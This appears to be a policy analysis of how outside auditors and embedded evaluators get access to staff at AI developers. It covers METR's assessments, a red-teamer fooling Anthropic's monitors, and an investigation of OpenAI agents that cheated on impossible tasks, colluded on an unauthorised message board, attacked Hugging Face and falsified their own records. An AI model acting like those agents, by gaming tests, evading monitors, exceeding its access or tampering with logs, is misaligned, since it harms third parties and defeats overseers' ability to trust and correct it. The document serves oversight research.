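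They also propose a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could write an equivalent of ISA 210 for AI. If Illinois recognised that standard as an accepted auditing standard, auditors there might gain a right to choose their interviewees without a new statute.

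### Why secure testing does not replace interviews

AVERI has shown that an evaluator can test a secret model without either side revealing its secrets. According to MINT Research, AVERI reported in August 2026 on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and it then gave Google a confidential report.

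One weakness of the method was that AVERI could not inspect all the code, and another was that Google's own services signed the proof that the enclave was running the approved software. But the method needed less than 5% more computing, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

A secure enclave can't protect what is said in an interview. Once an engineer has explained a training method to an auditor, only a promise of confidentiality keeps the explanation from spreading. As testing becomes more secure, developers may therefore find it easier to offer deep access to models than to people. That access would help considerably in finding out what a model can do, but very little in finding out whether the team ran the tests that the company's safety framework requires.

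### Proposals for investigating incidents and training

On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate an incident in which AI agents act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Updates*, the proposal covers the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings.

According to The Decoder, METR asks that investigators be able to interview staff, see complete transcripts, use the models involved, and search the training data with automated classifiers to count similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, developers could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

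Interviewing staff would help with some of METR's questions more than others. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, and an engineer on duty could say whether someone had switched one off for the test. It also wants them to ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, and the people designing those fixes know what they have already tried. But no employee can reliably answer another of METR's questions, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would have to run the model to find out.

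Permission to interview staff is of limited use if the agreed scope excludes the subject an auditor wants to ask about. On 29 July 2026, a day after METR published its list, OpenAI agreed the scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to MINT Research, the scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training. METR had proposed this as one of two main areas of inquiry.

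In October 2026 METR proposed a broader alignment assessment, which would study, without waiting for an incident, how badly a developer's AI agents could plausibly behave. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

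The comparison in that passage concerns code and infrastructure, but an employee studying the same questions would also ask the person who wrote the code. American nuclear rules grant inspectors access to the plant and to its workers separately. If an agreement with an AI developer promised only equivalent access to systems, an assessor could have all the source code but no access to anyone who could explain it.

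METR has also warned that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argues that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as other critical security systems. The risk of tampering weakens the usual assumption that logs are better evidence than memory. If an agent had deleted part of a transcript, an engineer who remembered an odd result might be an auditor's only lead. But staff often know what an agent did only because they read the same log, so interviews are a partial safeguard at best.

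Apollo Research is instead concerned that signs of deception may appear partway through training and disappear before release. In July 2026 it proposed that outsiders assess the training run itself by testing intermediate versions of the model, examining the training data, and reviewing what the developer did about warning signs. The review would cover every time staff added data, changed a training environment, or cleaned up the model's written reasoning.

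Apollo worries that a series of sensible corrections can add up to something harmful. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, the model may end up hiding its reasoning even though nobody intended that. A change record would show each correction. If the record left out what the researcher who made the corrections saw beforehand, which other fixes the team rejected or whether anybody objected, she could tell the auditors.

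Apollo doubts that it can sell these assessments to developers as help with fixing bugs, because a developer already investigates the failures that bother it and has little reason to look for others. Apollo stands to gain from more assessments, since it intends to conduct them, but its point is fair. It suggests that developers won't volunteer the interviews an outsider most needs.

### Who may be an assessor

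A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded assessors should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reported. An assessor with a valuable consulting contract might be less willing to keep asking for an interview with a reluctant engineer. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the assessment.

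Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding direct financial stakes and limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. For high-assurance audits, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage has also suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors.

Independence of this kind is valuable, but it can't substitute for access to staff. An independent auditor who may speak only to people on a pre-approved list can report honestly what they told her, but she may miss what other staff know.

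### The gap between an audit and an interview

The laws and proposals differ in how they would handle the skipped safety check. Suppose the form is marked complete, but an infrastructure engineer knows the check was skipped, and the company refuses to let the auditor interview her.

In Illinois, the company has met the basic duty by hiring an auditor. Refusing to let the auditor question staff would violate the Act only if the Act's access requirements, or an auditing standard it incorporates, entitled the auditor to question them. Under the European code, an evaluator could complain that her information was inadequate, and the company could respond by sending her the form. A company that signed the White House Accord could point out that it had promised an auditor and provided one.

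AVERI's framework would do better, depending on the level of the audit. A moderate audit covers staff in safety, security, policy and product, and a company could claim that an infrastructure engineer belongs to none of these groups. A high-assurance audit would include her if she counted as "relevant". If the company refused the interview without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. METR's July proposal would help only if the skipped check had contributed to an incident, because its investigations start only after one.

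The proposals with the best provisions on interviews aren't binding, and the duty in Illinois to hire an auditor doesn't by itself entitle the auditor to interview staff. A developer can therefore be audited every year without its engineers ever meeting an auditor. The drafters of the laws had some reason to be cautious. The industry has few auditors and its methods change every few months, so a detailed rule on interviews might soon look foolish.

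A short rule could avoid most of that problem by letting the auditor question any employee or contractor whose work bears on the safety framework, and by requiring the published summary to list every request the company refused. The rule would not need to specify how many interviews to hold or what to ask. Including contractors would avoid the gap in Britain's Companies Act.

Illinois has until January 2028 to add something like this. The Act directs the state's emergency management agency to issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general, and the agency can recommend changes to the Act in its annual report. Guidance would be quicker than an amendment, but a developer might challenge it in court if it created a right that the Act did not support. An amendment would be less open to that challenge, and the wide margins by which the original bill passed suggest that legislators might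 accept one if developers did not oppose it.

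## What auditors learned from staff at AI developers

The yearly audits in Illinois do not start until 2028, so the evidence on questioning staff at AI developers comes from companies that let outsiders in voluntarily. Most of it comes from METR. In 2026, METR assessed four developers at once, placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks, and spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR wrote the public account of each exercise and needs the same companies to invite it back, so its accounts are probably somewhat more favorable than those of an auditor that did not need another invitation.

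### The Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out as they work. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

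METR prepared a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public details METR could publish. No company could veto the combined public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR's executive summary does not list interviews among the things the companies provided. METR does thank employees for helping to work out the process, but helping an assessor get access to a model is different from answering questions about one's own work.

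METR had been more explicit about interviews a few months earlier, in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR listed three kinds of non-public evidence from the company: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and spoken answers from key employees.

METR could check some of what the four companies told it by testing their models, but other claims were harder to check. METR found that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work. Its *Progress Report* (2026) cites as part of the evidence the companies' own statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also tested models without their reasoning and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

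Those tests are good evidence of how the models behave, but they can't establish what the companies did in training. To find that out, an auditor would need the training records or a conversation with the researchers who chose the data and rewards. The researchers might also know whether training put accidental pressure on the models' reasoning, which a company could omit while truthfully describing its intentions.

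METR's evidence on misbehaviour by agents had a similar weakness. Some of it came from incidents that companies had reported privately, and each company presumably chose which to report. Staff who handle monitoring alerts could have told METR whether similar incidents had gone unreported.

The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. A company could therefore have read a damaging private report and withdrawn without readers ever learning that it took part.

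METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies shaped its choices. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Interviews would not solve this problem and might make it worse. If an engineer told METR something unflattering that no document confirmed, METR would have trouble calling the claim solidly defensible, so it would probably be among the first removed.

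### Three weeks inside Anthropic

One METR researcher, David Rein, worked much more closely with Anthropic's staff. He spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information, and its staff were available for questions and feedback throughout. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration, separately from the four-company assessment.

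Rein found several new vulnerabilities. METR says that some have since been fixed and that none severely undermines the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic could honestly have said on a questionnaire that it monitored its internal agents, but Rein could test that answer. When a system behaved oddly, he could ask an engineer whether she had intended it, and use her reply to choose his next test.

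Feedback from staff can also protect the company from false alarms. For example, an outsider who gets past one monitor may not know that a second one covers the same activity, which an engineer could quickly point out.

The placement gave METR evidence it could not have got from a description of the monitoring. Acting in place of an AI model, Rein disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But METR also concluded that monitors covering his notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same. METR used these results in the Frontier Risk Report. It had no similar test for Google, Meta or OpenAI, so it had to rely more on what those companies told it about their monitoring.

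It is hard to tell how much the conversations contributed, because Rein was attacking the systems as well as asking about them. A later exercise at OpenAI offers a rough comparison. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, and in October METR reported that they had also found new vulnerabilities. The two testers had an escort and could talk to only some of the technical staff.

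Skilled testers can evidently find flaws without free access to staff. They might have found more with it, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have, because the companies' systems differ and OpenAI had twice as many testers.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

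ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat instead. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly because they hoped to learn how the test was scored. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

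On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI then invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts for the last visit.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | How complete they were |
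|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Unknown; METR felt unable to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the activity on the message board |

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the three relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that they made errors and often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and could not rule out that they had lied. These problems made human witnesses more valuable than they would be in an investigation with a few hundred pages of logs.

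### What the nine researchers contributed

METR asked to speak with researchers who were investigating the incident, and spoke with nine in some depth over the six days. It had interviewed about eight by the end of the first visit, so most of the interviews took place before it had the fullest data, though it could ask researchers more questions when it returned.

Staff helped METR understand the transcripts it had received. During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Such a search could easily miss an agent that had helped the attack without using any of the search terms.

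METR could check for itself how much was missing from the transcripts. It took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

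OpenAI responded by running a simpler search, similar to one METR had proposed, and supplying 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR identified the likely author of 99 messages out of 100.

The fuller data changed METR's findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days it first offered, METR would have published without knowing about them. METR found them mostly through sampling and the extra transcripts, though questions to staff also helped.

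The interviews also produced information about events outside the agreed period of investigation, which OpenAI had defined as 26 June to 13 July. Several researchers said the models involved had tended to set up improvised, unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. OpenAI also said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had used such boards in training since May, so the interviews mainly backed up something the company was willing to disclose.

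The researchers' statements do not establish when anyone at OpenAI first noticed the boards. Staff could have watched them appear in May, or found them in August by searching old records. Which of these happened matters a great deal for judging how well OpenAI was supervising its agents. An auditor with a wider remit would have asked each researcher when she found out and whom she told.

Agents on the board often followed requests from other agents. One researcher said a possible cause was that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases. METR could not pursue this because how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

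This is probably the best example from 2026 of what an interview can add. The transcripts showed METR what the agents did in July, but somebody who knew about the training could suggest why. To test that suggestion, METR would have needed the training records or a version of the model trained without that material.

Staff were less useful as a check on METR's own conclusions. In its searches, METR found that agents only rarely tried to hide from humans, and the OpenAI researchers had the same impression. They also said a separate search for severe deception, still under way, had found nothing notable. But these researchers worked for the company under investigation and were studying much the same transcripts, so their agreement is only weak further support for METR's conclusions.

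METR's copy of the message board left out about 18.8 million other entries from the same part of OpenAI's system. Besides talking with METR, an OpenAI researcher helped it examine these entries and confirm that they did not look like deliberate messages.

For some facts, METR had only OpenAI's statement. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign that they weren't. OpenAI also attested that nothing critical to the incident was missing from the days between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which METR saw only one transcript. METR makes clear when it is relaying a statement by OpenAI.

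### What stayed out of scope

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes.

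OpenAI told METR that it chose its dates because a model first gained administrator access to the system that later hosted the message board on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. METR's transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the 13 July date, but METR was not allowed to check the 26 June date. The chosen dates left out the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

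The days before the attack show why these limits matter. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in the system they were using to communicate, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations. On 6 July it replaced the system with a fresh copy, which it says erased the messages. On 7 July it approved restarting the experiments, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

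METR could describe this sequence but could not assess the decision to restart. An accident investigator would want to ask whoever approved it whether they knew about the earlier message board and whether anybody argued for waiting. The people who ran the experiments might remember objections that nobody wrote down. METR had asked to meet researchers investigating the incident, who may or may not have been involved in the restart.

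A narrow scope was defensible, because three people with six days could not have properly examined the agents' behaviour, the safeguards and the management decisions, and OpenAI's staff were still busy with their own investigation. But OpenAI largely chose what to leave out, and it left out most of the questions about its own conduct. The public got a detailed account of what the agents did but learned much less about what OpenAI's staff did.

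### A strong precedent or a restrictive one

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to feedback. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

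METR did not name the nine researchers, which protects them from public attention but does little to protect them from their employer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thanks OpenAI for facilitating the conversations with staff, so OpenAI presumably knew who took part. That may have seemed harmless in August, but OpenAI later dismissed, for disputed reasons, employees who had worked with outside evaluators.

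METR says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Its main evidence is that OpenAI let investigators in while its own inquiry was still going on, answered their questions, and twice extended the visit when they complained about gaps in the data.

One reader praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. If companies would not agree to this, the reader wanted a law requiring it after severe incidents.

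Both have a point, because OpenAI did more than its agreement required, giving the investigators six days when it had promised two. Another company with the same agreement could have sent them home on 31 July, when they had less than half of the relevant transcripts and no way to know it. A good precedent would be an agreement that included the extra visits and fuller data from the start.

METR also acknowledges that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident. It says this affected some of its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

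### Two later investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for an investigation of its own incidents. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and on 9 September it reported a fourth case. It had already reviewed 141,006 test sessions but missed a set of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI's first set of transcripts was also incomplete. An auditor who receives records from a company therefore has good reason to question the people who searched for them.

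Anthropic engaged METR for an initial eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend this. Anthropic said it would give METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and would allow the employees to share confidential information.

With that permission, employees don't have to guess what they may say. With access to transcripts from other periods, METR could also follow up on a remark like the one about message boards in May. The announced terms do not specify who chooses the employees or whether a manager may sit in.

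METR's list of updates included no report on these incidents as of 23 November 2026. The list also omitted the Hugging Face report, so METR may have published its findings elsewhere.

On 5 November METR published a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study used interviews with employees and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

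The study helps show how far to trust what staff say. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in interviews and informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores, meanwhile, had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

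The two figures measure different things, so the employees were not necessarily wrong. A researcher may write code 12 times as fast and still wait for an experiment to finish. People also find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help. An auditor relying only on the interviews could easily have overstated the acceleration, but without them would have known less about how staff were using the models.

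Much of what METR learned did not reach the public. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

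McCandlish's reason was that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from everyone. A government body could give METR's estimate a second check by reading the full report in confidence and questioning the same researchers, without revealing the details to competitors.

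## The terms offered to embedded assessors in 2026

Each of METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI lasted days or weeks and was arranged on its own terms. In September 2026 both companies promised a more lasting arrangement that would give embedded assessors roughly the access of an employee. In November OpenAI announced agreements with its first four assessors, which give them much less access to staff than an employee has. Anthropic chose a consulting firm that was already its business partner.

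### What "employee-like" could mean

In September, leaders of AI companies called for the industry to pace its development of the most capable models, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged first, and its offer included conversations with staff. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

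Altman's phrase does not specify which employee he had in mind. Companies restrict access to their secrets, and an engineer who works on the ChatGPT app may be unable to open the training code for an unreleased model. OpenAI could therefore keep some files from assessors and still claim, with some justification, to be treating them like staff. But almost any employee can message a colleague she has never met, ask who runs a particular check, and read what her team wrote about it last month. Limits on whom assessors may talk to are much harder to reconcile with Altman's phrase than limits on which files they may open.

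Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, thinks auditors need an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. An employee who notices something odd outside her own project can ask about it, which a contractor hired to test one thing has no standing to do.

His former colleague Mikita Balesni also understood Altman to have promised continued access. In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni wrote that in the week he left OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access and scope. He asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer.

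On 29 September Apollo Research also publicly called for "employee-equivalent access", because tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In principles published the next day, it said it wanted assessors to try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one at a time. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

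Seven weeks later Apollo signed an agreement that gave it considerably less access than an employee has. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo presumably signed because it thought four months inside OpenAI on poor terms would teach it more than staying outside. UA.News reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

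### The four agreements

OpenAI's terms are still an improvement on its earlier practice. *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) contains its answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. OpenAI wrote that several outside groups, including METR, Apollo and the American and British government institutes, had tested early and near-final versions of its model o3. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Under the 2026 agreements, assessors work inside the company, see material from training, and publish their findings themselves.

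On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. All four will work mainly on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and on the safeguards around models in training and internal use. The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as thezvi quotes it, with details from Mother Jones, UA.News and the NPR report.

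| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | OpenAI's description sets none | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | OpenAI's description sets none |
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
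| Contact with employees | Those OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest names | Not in OpenAI's list of METR's access | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work |
| Internal Slack messages | No | No | No | No |
| Publication | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Findings, but no results about internal-only models | Findings as the collaboration progresses |

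Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and a run is one continuous stretch of this training.

OpenAI's general offer included discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, but OpenAI made all access depend on "what each evaluation needs". It listed "researchers who can provide context" among the resources for Apollo and Transluce, but listed no researchers for METR. That is probably why Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees.

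The difference follows partly from what each group is assessing. METR can look for misbehaviour in a training run mostly by reading transcripts and testing checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. Transluce is asking whether OpenAI's tests miss anything, so it needs to talk to the people who wrote them. But METR also has reason to want to talk to staff. In the Hugging Face investigation, it could not follow up a researcher's remark about training because training was out of scope. Now it is assessing a training run, and those who designed the run's rewards would be the obvious people to ask.

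Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than in METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

Goodfire's position is different again, because OpenAI's own researchers will use its findings to improve safety. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a group that debugs a company's training for the company's benefit is closer to a consultant than to an external auditor.

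In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. A company with trade secrets has good reason to vet outsiders, as states do with nuclear inspectors. But when it also selects the staff to be questioned, it has a say over who takes part on both sides of the interview.

The lack of access to Slack, the messaging tool, makes this worse. Apollo may suggest employees it would like to meet, but it first has to know who they are, and an ordinary employee would often find that out by searching old messages. Apollo does get records of the interventions that staff made during training. If those records name the person who made each change, they would be a decent substitute for Slack in identifying those staff.

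### Apollo's rules for talking to staff

In two stages, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion here means a model undermining the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. At least two of these claims are partly about what staff did, because staff chose the rewards that might have encouraged subversion and read the alerts that would show it during internal use.

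OpenAI pre-approves the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential subjects. Nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so this restriction applies to almost every useful conversation. Apollo must also log formal conversations and use OpenAI's equipment for its work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

A log is good practice for an auditor, who may need to show months later what somebody told her. Its effect on candour depends on who can read it. If OpenAI can, an employee has to assume that her manager might find out what she said, so the interview is not private even if the manager is absent.

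If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with her. OpenAI therefore learns that she wants to talk before she can find out whether Apollo considers her concern important.

In the worked example, the auditor had a 47% chance that at least one of the six people who knew about the skipped check would approach it unasked. Suppose that a rule like Apollo's cut each person's willingness to do so from 10% to 2%. The auditor's chance would fall to

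$$1-(1-0.02)^{6}\approx 0.11$$

The 2% is a guess. The rule mostly affects employees who approached an outsider because they didn't want to raise the problem inside the company. A confident employee with a good relationship with her manager might not mind the rule, but she can usually raise the problem internally.

OpenAI has a defensible reason for wanting some rule like this. Without one, a talkative employee could give an assessor secrets unrelated to safety. A milder rule would let Apollo hear the concern first and then tell OpenAI its general subject without giving the employee's name. OpenAI would learn what kind of information had left the approved channel, and the employee would face less risk, though a manager of a small team might still guess who it was.

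Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The second condition is sound, since a careful auditor would check an employee's account against a document or a test result anyway.

The attestation is more awkward, because a company will attest to good news more readily than to bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff tell Apollo 20 relevant things that it cannot prove, of which 12 reflect well on OpenAI and 8 reflect badly. OpenAI attests to 11 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. The staff statements in the published report could all be true, but about 85% of them would be favourable, compared with 60% of those Apollo heard.

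If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. In the example, a reader who learned that OpenAI had declined seven times would know to distrust the 85%, but she wouldn't know why it had declined. A statement could be false, or true and embarrassing, or OpenAI might have been unable to check it. Apollo can't clear this up by printing the statement, so its description of the gap would have to be rather vague.

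### One disclosure followed through the rules

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at OpenAI who is not on the pre-approved list knows that a monitor for internal AI agents was off for nine days in October. A colleague had switched it off to fix a fault and forgotten to switch it back on. This bears directly on the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, since nobody would have seen an attempt in those nine days.

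A staff member with something to disclose first has to decide whether to approach Apollo, and she may know that Apollo will have to involve OpenAI. If she decides against it, Apollo won't know there was anything to report, and neither will the readers of its report.

If she approaches Apollo, Apollo asks OpenAI for permission to talk to her. OpenAI might agree, or it might suggest the head of the monitoring team, who is already on the list. He may know about the nine days, or he may honestly describe only how the monitor is supposed to work. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose that it asked to speak to an employee and could not. A careful reader would then know that Apollo had missed something but would not know what it was.

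Now suppose OpenAI agrees and she explains what happened. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. If the agreement doesn't cover October or the model the monitor watched, Apollo is not entitled to the records that would confirm her account. It can ask for them and tell readers if OpenAI refuses.

If the matter is in scope, Apollo looks at the monitoring records. A nine-day gap in them would be independent proof, so Apollo could report the lapse without an attestation or any mention of the engineer. The rules work well in this case because Apollo learned from the conversation where to look, but they would not work if OpenAI withheld the records. The terms let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, though OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it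 is unfavourable.

Without the records, Apollo needs the attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI gives it, readers learn that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that Apollo heard something from staff that it could not confirm, and that this weakens its conclusion about internal use.

OpenAI can then ask for redactions. It might argue that the dates and the monitor's name would help an attacker, in which case Apollo could perhaps report that monitoring had lapsed for a time but not when or where. OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But a detail can easily be both unfavourable and confidential, and an outsider would struggle to prove which was the real reason for the redaction.

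The worst point for the disclosure to stop, for the reader, is before an engineer writes to Apollo, because Apollo then doesn't know that anything is missing. If it stops at any later point, Apollo knows and can say so in its report. Apollo's rights to explain refusals are valuable, but they don't help if the engineer never writes, and the rule on unlisted employees gives her a reason not to.

### The criticisms and OpenAI's replies

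Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers". Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, all three dismissed safety researchers argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, was less harsh. He called METR's agreement extremely narrow, mainly because it covers one large training run, but considered the four collaborations reasonable in themselves. On this view, the problem is presenting them as fulfilling Altman's pledge. thezvi agrees and would be content with the agreements as a first step towards better ones.

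Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and to those that matter most for judging key safety claims. This access is valuable, because outside testers went years without unreleased models, training data and checkpoints. But the reply does not address Von Arx's complaint, which was about access to people.

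OpenAI's statement to NPR addressed that complaint more directly, arguing in part that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. The industry has not agreed on any, but OpenAI could have borrowed financial auditors' rule on access to staff, and Apollo had published its principles in September. Altman's own phrase was also a standard of sorts. The lack of an industry standard could explain why his promise was vague, but it doesn't explain well why the terms were narrower than the promise.

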